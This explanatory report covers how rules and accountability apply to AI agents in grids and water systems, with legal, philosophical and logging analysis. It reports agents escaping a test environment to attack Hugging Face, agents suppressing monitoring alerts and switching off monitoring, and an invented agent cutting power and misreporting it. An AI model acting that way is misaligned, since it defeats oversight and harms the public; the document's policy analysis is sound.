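The company must first decide whether the cyber security standards apply to the AI system. The standards mainly cover equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open high-voltage breakers would easily meet that test. It is less clear whether a system that only advises dispatchers would, because a person decides whether to act on its advice. The standards are therefore less likely to cover a bad update to an advisory system, even though it might mislead every dispatcher on a shift.

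Even when CIP-010 applies, it requires only security checks. These would show whether an update had weakened a password or opened a network port, but not whether the model now gave worse switching advice. A company would have to test that separately, for example by running the old and new models on the same past emergencies. Ampyx Cyber recommends starting with an inventory of every AI tool, what it connects to and who uses it.

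Most local power lines fall outside NERC's standards, so a system that restores power to a street is governed mainly by state rules. For most water treatment works that filter surface water, federal rules limit the filtered water's cloudiness to 0.3 units in at least 95% of each month's measurements, and to 1 unit at any time. States certify the people who run the works. A water company that exceeds these limits is in breach whether an operator or an agent chose the chemical dose, but the limits do not cover how the company supervises the agent.

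### AI in American federal agencies

The White House budget office, OMB, gave federal agencies binding instructions on AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, such as dams and electrical grids, is high-impact.

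Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must train its operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless they obtain a waiver.

Memorandum M-25-21 does not apply to private utilities, but it covers some important infrastructure. The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Department of Energy, runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest. If Bonneville used an AI system to recommend emergency switching, the memorandum would probably apply even if a dispatcher approved every step. The EU's draft examples could exclude a similar system because a person makes the decision. The American approach fits the evidence on automation bias better.

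### Two sets of joint advice

CISA and its partners from six other countries published their principles for AI in operational technology in December 2025. The document describes its guidance as voluntary, but that guidance is more specific than most of the binding rules.

The agencies want companies to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend intervention points, where the system cannot continue without a person. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger one. For example, an AI agent that controls dosing might have to stop for approval whenever a separate meter's reading of the river differed from its own.

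They also recommend thresholds for returning to a system without AI. For example, if the agent's predictions of water quality were wrong by more than a set amount three times in a row, a simple controller could take over the pump. Staff would have to add the agent's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace the agent, to their existing safety and emergency plans.

The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". They do not say which humans, but advise companies to divide responsibilities clearly among themselves, their suppliers and any contractors. They say a purchase contract should let the operator switch off AI features and require the supplier to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice. The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office systems better than industrial ones, and that AI may not meet the safety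 certifications that infrastructure requires.

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners published their guide to AI agents, which is also advisory. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, should decide when it needs approval. The guide also recommends that agents stop and ask when uncertain. An agent may therefore ask more often than the company's rules require, but never less often. If an agent tries to delete a log, a person should review the request before it goes ahead.

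This advice does not fit well with what companies already do. The guide itself says that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical work. Duke Energy's planning agents could count as low-risk, because engineers can catch mistakes before anyone connects a power station. A mobile network that diagnoses faults and changes its own configuration is harder to reconcile with the guide. So are the Chinese dispatch agents, although China did not help write it.

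The guide's recommendations are similarly in tension. It recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited in this way would never take. The agencies most likely want companies to start with low-risk tasks but expect some to go further. They advise against relying on agents to behave predictably until security practices and standards mature. A company that goes further now can still follow the advice on approval, but it should not claim that the guide endorses its use of the agent.

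### Britain, Australia and China

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. The guidance explains how energy companies can meet their existing duties and match their safeguards to the risk, but it creates no new ones.

The binding British rules are the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They require essential services, including energy and water companies, to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the systems they depend on. Regulators can fine companies up to £17 million. A company that gave an agent unrestricted access to its pumps could well break these rules, which do not specify when a person must approve an action. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 extends the regime to data centres, many IT service companies and businesses that remotely control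 large amounts of electricity use.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has issued best-practice guidance for government bodies in an addendum specifically on AI agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the addendum calls for a human in or on the loop, clear human accountability and decision records that auditors can check. It also recommends "control towers", central points from which staff can oversee an agency's agents. Private infrastructure operators come under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which requires many of them to maintain a risk management programme. That programme should cover an agent that could disrupt the service, but the Act lets the company choose the form of oversight.

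China's binding rules for the grid resemble NERC's in one respect. They require dispatchers to complete training and pass an assessment before starting work, and forbid others to interfere with dispatchers' orders. Security rules in force since January 2025 require power companies to separate the networks that control equipment from their office networks, and to authenticate communications between control centres and sites. An agent that drafts plans on an office network would have to get across that separation before it could operate any grid equipment.

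China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a dispatch model that a grid company uses internally. Official policy encourages such models, and a 2025 plan for AI in energy aims to have at least five specialised large models in extensive use by 2027 in industries such as power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas. The person who confirms each instruction in Xiong'an may therefore have that role more because of the utility's own procedures than because of any rule about AI.

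### Who must do what

| Who | Main duty or advice | Status in December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of high-risk infrastructure AI in the EU | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Older designs are exempt until they change significantly |
| Critical entity using such a system in the EU | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | Binding from 2 December 2027 | No limit on an overseer's workload |
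| Any organisation using AI in the EU | Support its staff's AI literacy | Binding | No minimum level of skill |
| High-voltage grid operator in the US | Employ certified operators, submit automatic schemes for review and control software changes | Binding | No specific rule for AI commands; updates in a supplier's cloud may escape |
| US federal agency | Test, monitor and oversee high-impact AI | Binding | Private utilities are outside it |
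| US water company | Meet water-quality limits and use certified operators | Binding | No rule on how to supervise an agent |
| Infrastructure operator in a country behind the joint guides | Add intervention points and fallbacks; give agents only low-risk tasks | Voluntary | Some existing uses already go further |
| British energy or water company | Manage risks to its network and information systems | Binding; Ofgem's AI guidance is voluntary | No rule on when a person must approve |
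| Australian government body | Keep people in or on the loop and keep records of decisions | The agent addendum is voluntary | Private operators follow a separate law |
| Chinese grid company | Use qualified dispatchers and separate its control networks | Binding | No specific limit on an internal dispatch agent |

None of the binding rules in the table sets a minimum share of an agent's mistakes that its overseers must catch. A company could train certified operators, give them a stop button and keep perfect logs, and still not know whether they would refuse a dangerous request. The rules therefore allow the hollow oversight that Green warns about. Regulators could narrow this gap by asking companies for the results of tests with planted errors.

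The rules also tend to apply to one company or one kind of equipment, while an agent's effects can spread further. A telecoms agent that shuts down part of a mobile network may cut the link to a pumping station without either company breaking the rules that apply to it. The operators could agree in advance which agent actions require a call to the other control room, but the rules described here do not specifically oblige them to.

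## Who is accountable when an agent acts alone?

Suppose a power company's AI agent cuts power to 12,000 homes at 2 a.m., three hours after a supplier updated its model. The one operator on duty is watching six sites. Investigators can check whether anybody broke the oversight rules, but that is only part of what people mean when they ask who is accountable.

| Kind of accountability | What it involves | What usually triggers it |
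|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | Giving an account of what happened and why | Having had a part in the event |
| Moral blame | Criticism, guilt or an apology | Doing wrong with enough knowledge and control to have acted differently |
| Regulatory penalty | A fine, an order or the loss of a licence | Breaking a rule, often whether or not anyone meant to |
| Liability to pay | Compensation for a loss | Causing the loss through carelessness or a defective product |

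Liability, the duty to explain what happened, and blame can fall on different people. A company may have to pay for damage that nobody in it could have prevented, and an operator may have to give investigators a full account of her shift without deserving any blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The term "responsibility gap" became well known in 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

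1. We can justly hold a person responsible only if she had suitable control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for it when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns on the job changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a given situation.
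4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
6. It would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for those actions.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. The lift was also bound to make some mistakes, since it learned by trial and error.

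The weakest step in Matthias's argument is from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of control. The manufacturer can't predict who will be left waiting, but it knows that somebody will, and it could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But engineers often accept responsibility for risks that they know only as probabilities. He also accepts that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lifts without a proper warning, in which case someone would be responsible after all.

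Many of today's agents also differ from the machines Matthias had in mind. A language-model agent may accumulate memories, but its model often stays the same until a supplier replaces it. The replacement is a decision people make at a known time, so investigators can trace it more easily than a machine's gradual learning. His premise about supervision fits today's agents better, since many events on a grid are too fast for anyone to follow. However, under the tracing condition, someone who acted long before the event can still be responsible for it.

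### Is there a gap at all?

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). His reasoning, as John Danaher summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), is that if we can trace responsibility to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and we can't sensibly blame a machine, then nobody is a fitting target for blame and it was a mistake to demand one. This is logically neat, but it offers little to someone hurt in the power cut. It implies that he was wrong to look for a culprit, when the lack of one is what worried Matthias.

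*Find the Gap*, a reply to both Matthias and Tigard, makes a stronger objection to the original argument. People rarely have full knowledge or control even when no machine is involved. A manager can't predict everything a new employee will do, yet we still hold managers responsible for whom they hire and how they supervise. We do this partly because it makes people more responsible in future. On this view, we could hold a power company to account for its agent partly to make the company more careful with the next one.

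Tigard wants people to be able to demand answers from technological systems. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he notes that blame or praise makes sense only if its target can understand and respond, and that people adjust when these capacities are missing or unusual. An agent can't feel shame, but engineers can build it so that others can find out what it did.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. A culpability gap arises when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to one another, as when a dispatcher can't tell a colleague why the plan she approved cut off one district and spared the next. A public accountability gap arises when a public body can't explain a decision to citizens, for example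 because a private contractor keeps the software secret. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when engineers or managers don't realise that preventing it is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

A remedy for one of these gaps may leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the customers without explaining anything to them. A more transparent model would help the dispatcher explain her plan but would not make an indifferent manager care about night staffing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the hope that a single legal or technical tool will fix everything. They also point out that large organisations produced such gaps before machines could learn. Optus's emergency-call failure happened without AI, with many people each handling a small part of the problem.

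Some philosophers accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable care. They think society can tolerate this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we have already settled the hard question of what reasonable care means for AI. Bridge builders have detailed codes based on long experience, but there is no accepted limit on how many sites one person may watch at night while an agent runs them.

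### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in a paper she first presented in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

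One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved no AI. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the control system had sent the command to close it. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators had acted wrongly, but it also criticised their training, the procedures, the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

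In a more recent case that did involve AI, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The company had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

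Elish's idea is therefore a warning about who tends to get blamed, and the operator may still deserve some of the blame. To judge how much, investigators have to compare the operator's position with that of everyone else involved.

### The power cut, party by party

These further details of the power cut are all invented. The power company bought its agent from an integrator, which had built it on another company's language model. The agent is allowed to open breakers without approval to relieve an overload. At 11 p.m., a new version of the model goes live automatically. At 2 a.m., a sensor at a substation stops reporting. The old version would have referred the problem to the operator, but the new one fills in the missing value from an old reading, misidentifies a transformer as overloaded and disconnects three feeders.

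The operator is busy with a real fault at another site. The agent has reported that it prevented an overload, so she leaves the message for later. She discovers the mistake after 40 minutes, and the power is back by 3 a.m. By then a man who depends on an electric oxygen machine is seriously ill in hospital, and a bakery has lost its night's production.

| Party | What it knew | What it could change | What it had promised |
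|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The new version guessed missing values more often in tests | The model, and how clearly it warned customers | To publish its test results, which it did on page 60 of a technical report |
| Integrator | An update was coming, but not how it would handle a lost sensor | Its own tests, and whether updates went live automatically | To test every new version before customers received it |
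| Power company | One operator covered six sites at night, and the agent could act alone | Staffing, the agent's permissions and the terms of the contract | To have a trained operator supervise the agent at all times |
| Operator | The agent usually worked; nobody had told her about the update | The breakers, once she noticed the mistake | To deal with the most urgent alarm first |
| Regulator | The company's written plan, including the night staffing | The conditions on which the company could use the agent | To protect customers |

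The operator must explain what she did, but it is hard to blame her, because she kept her promise and the agent's message gave her a reason to attend to the other fault. If the company disciplined her and changed nothing else, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Most of the blame belongs to the integrator and the power company. The integrator broke a specific promise about testing, because a proper test would have included a lost sensor. The power company promised constant supervision and then drew up a rota that made it impossible. It could also have prevented the outage with a simple rule outside the agent that blocks switching when a reading is missing.

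The developer's position is less clear. It disclosed the problem, but in a place where few customers would look, and it may not have known that anyone was using the model to open breakers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what model developers, system providers and users know. The regulator accepted a plan without asking for evidence that it worked. The regulator will probably not have to pay anybody, but it owes the public an explanation.

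Several parties share responsibility here, so there is no responsibility gap. The difficulty is in dividing it. A culpability gap would be more plausible if the developer and the integrator had both tested the model with lost sensors and found nothing wrong, the company had staffed the control room well, and the agent had still failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the customers would be owed an explanation, and some perhaps money.

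### Who pays under European law?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the previous directive, from 1985, still covers older ones. Under the new directive's recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the change, even if the change is a software update. A substantial update could therefore bring an older agent under the new rules.

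A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anybody was careless. The maker may therefore have to pay even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. The integrator could be liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. Either company could still be liable for a defect that arrived after the sale if it came in an update under that company's control.

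The directive also helps claimants get evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. In the power cut case, this defence would probably fail because the developer's tests had revealed the behaviour.

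Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, mainly injury and damage to private property or data. The man in hospital might succeed, but the bakery could not claim for its lost production. The directive is also aimed at those who make and sell products, so it usually does not cover a power company that merely uses an agent, unless the company has substantially modified it. Electricity counts as a product, so a surge that destroys a television may be covered, but it is doubtful that this extends to electricity that is never delivered.

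The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims against users such as the power company easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that the power company was careless therefore depend on each country's own law.

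### Tariffs that limit liability in the United States

An American utility may have much stronger protection. Its tariff, filed with the regulator, sets its prices and terms of service. Many tariffs exclude liability for outages caused by ordinary carelessness, so customers have to prove gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Courts have often upheld these limits, partly because the cost of compensating everyone after a large blackout would end up in customers' bills.

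After the New York blackout of 1977, these rules helped determine who could recover damages. A jury found the utility, Con Edison, grossly negligent and awarded a grocery company $40,500. But Julius Strauss, a tenant who fell on a dark staircase in his building, could not recover anything from the utility. In 1985, the state's highest court ruled that Con Edison owed him no duty there because his landlord was the customer for the shared parts of the building. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits over the 2021 storm.

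If the power cut happened under such a tariff, the bakery would have to show that leaving one person in charge of six sites was grossly negligent. It might instead sue the integrator or the developer, which the tariff may not protect, but that claim could also fail because American courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses. Where such claims succeed, a supplier might pay for an outage that the utility was better placed to prevent. Utilities would then have less reason to be careful, unless regulators imposed penalties that the utilities could not pass on to customers.

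### California's suit against OpenAI

A San Francisco court may soon have to consider whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack by its AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

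The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If most of them came after July, they would be weaker evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

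OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a company spokesperson says the suit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This claim may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the risk look more foreseeable if the laboratories had identified the problem before July.

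Whether a court finds the harm foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it describes what happened. On a narrow description, perhaps nobody could have predicted that these agents would attack this company on that day. On a broad one, the question is whether OpenAI should have expected agents with advanced hacking skills to get out of a weak test environment. Matthias's argument relies on the narrow description, and California's on the broad one. For the power cut, the broad question is whether the companies should have expected a new model to handle missing data differently, and they clearly should have.

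The suit may not settle the question of foreseeability. California's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, under general laws not written for AI. The court could decide the unfair competition claim based on whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The state wants orders that would change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

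The suit might clarify what happened even if it never leads to a judgment on blame. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the exchange of evidence before trial could give a fuller account. California alleges that OpenAI has withheld details from the state's investigators, which the company denies. A settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence private.

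California's lawyers also warn of attacks on power grids and emergency infrastructure. The suit concerns a developer's tests, not a utility's use of an agent, so a ruling would not apply directly to the power cut. But after such a public case, a utility would struggle to claim it had never considered that an agent might exceed its permissions.

### The records that accountability needs

After the power cut, investigators could fill in the table of what each party knew only if the right records had survived.

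| Record | What it would show about the power cut |
|---|---|
| A distinct identity for each agent | Which agent opened the breakers, and who had authorised it |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | That the model had changed at 11 p.m. |
| Inputs | That a sensor reading was missing and the agent used an old one |
| Commands, as the equipment received them | Which breakers opened and when, whatever the agent reported |
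| Alerts and approvals | What the operator saw, what she did, and what else she was dealing with |

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. If several agents share one password, the log can't show which of them acted. But even when each agent has a distinct identity, if an attacker takes over a trusted agent, its actions will look legitimate in the log. The log should therefore also record which person or agent asked for each action and who delegated the power to do so.

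Investigators can't simply run the agent again to find out why it acted, because the same prompt may lead to a different action. They need the inputs it received at the time. The agencies admit that full logs can be so large and repetitive that the important parts are hard to find. A utility could keep inputs and commands in full and store the agent's long chains of reasoning more cheaply.

The agencies also advise against giving agents write access to logs. The gateway between the agent and the plant can write the log instead. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

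Engineers can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the new fingerprint. If somebody alters an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. Someone who controlled the entire log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its regulator. This makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't ensure that entries were accurate when they were recorded.

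The clocks have to agree as well. After the 2003 blackout in North America, investigators struggled to put events in order because many recorders were not synchronised, and they recommended that utilities synchronise them. If the agent's clock were two minutes slow, the agent might seem to have opened the breakers before the sensor failed.

Companies should also keep the records long enough to cover later legal claims. The AI Act's minimum of six months may be too short, because the Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could obey the AI Act and still have deleted the evidence by the time someone harmed by a power cut sued.

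### Reporting incidents

Outsiders can ask for these records only if they know that something went wrong. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
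- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A company that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. These duties, like the Act's oversight duties, will start to apply to infrastructure agents in December 2027.

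The word "irreversible" could exclude many outages. In the power cut, supply returned within an hour, so the integrator might have no duty to report it as a disruption of infrastructure. The integrator would have to report the harm to the man's health if that harm was serious and the agent probably caused it. If his machine had had a good battery, the same malfunction might have gone unreported under the Act. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act.

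Older duties apply to the infrastructure company whether or not AI was involved. Under the EU's NIS2 cyber security directive, operators of essential services must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. American utilities must tell the Department of Energy when more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour, but the power cut would not reach that threshold. These reports show that a service failed, but they may not mention that an agent caused the failure unless the form requires it.

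A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most advanced AI models a separate duty to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. An agent that escapes and damages only computers may not meet that condition, although it could fall under another part of the definition.

Near misses mostly go unreported. If a safety layer had blocked the agent's command at 2 a.m., nobody would have lost power, and the other companies using the same model might never have heard about it. Aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which pilots and others can report safety problems. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the US aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty.

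A similar system for infrastructure would let an operator report an agent's misleading message without being blamed for it. The protection should cover the operator's honest mistakes but not a company's decision to keep running an agent after several such reports.
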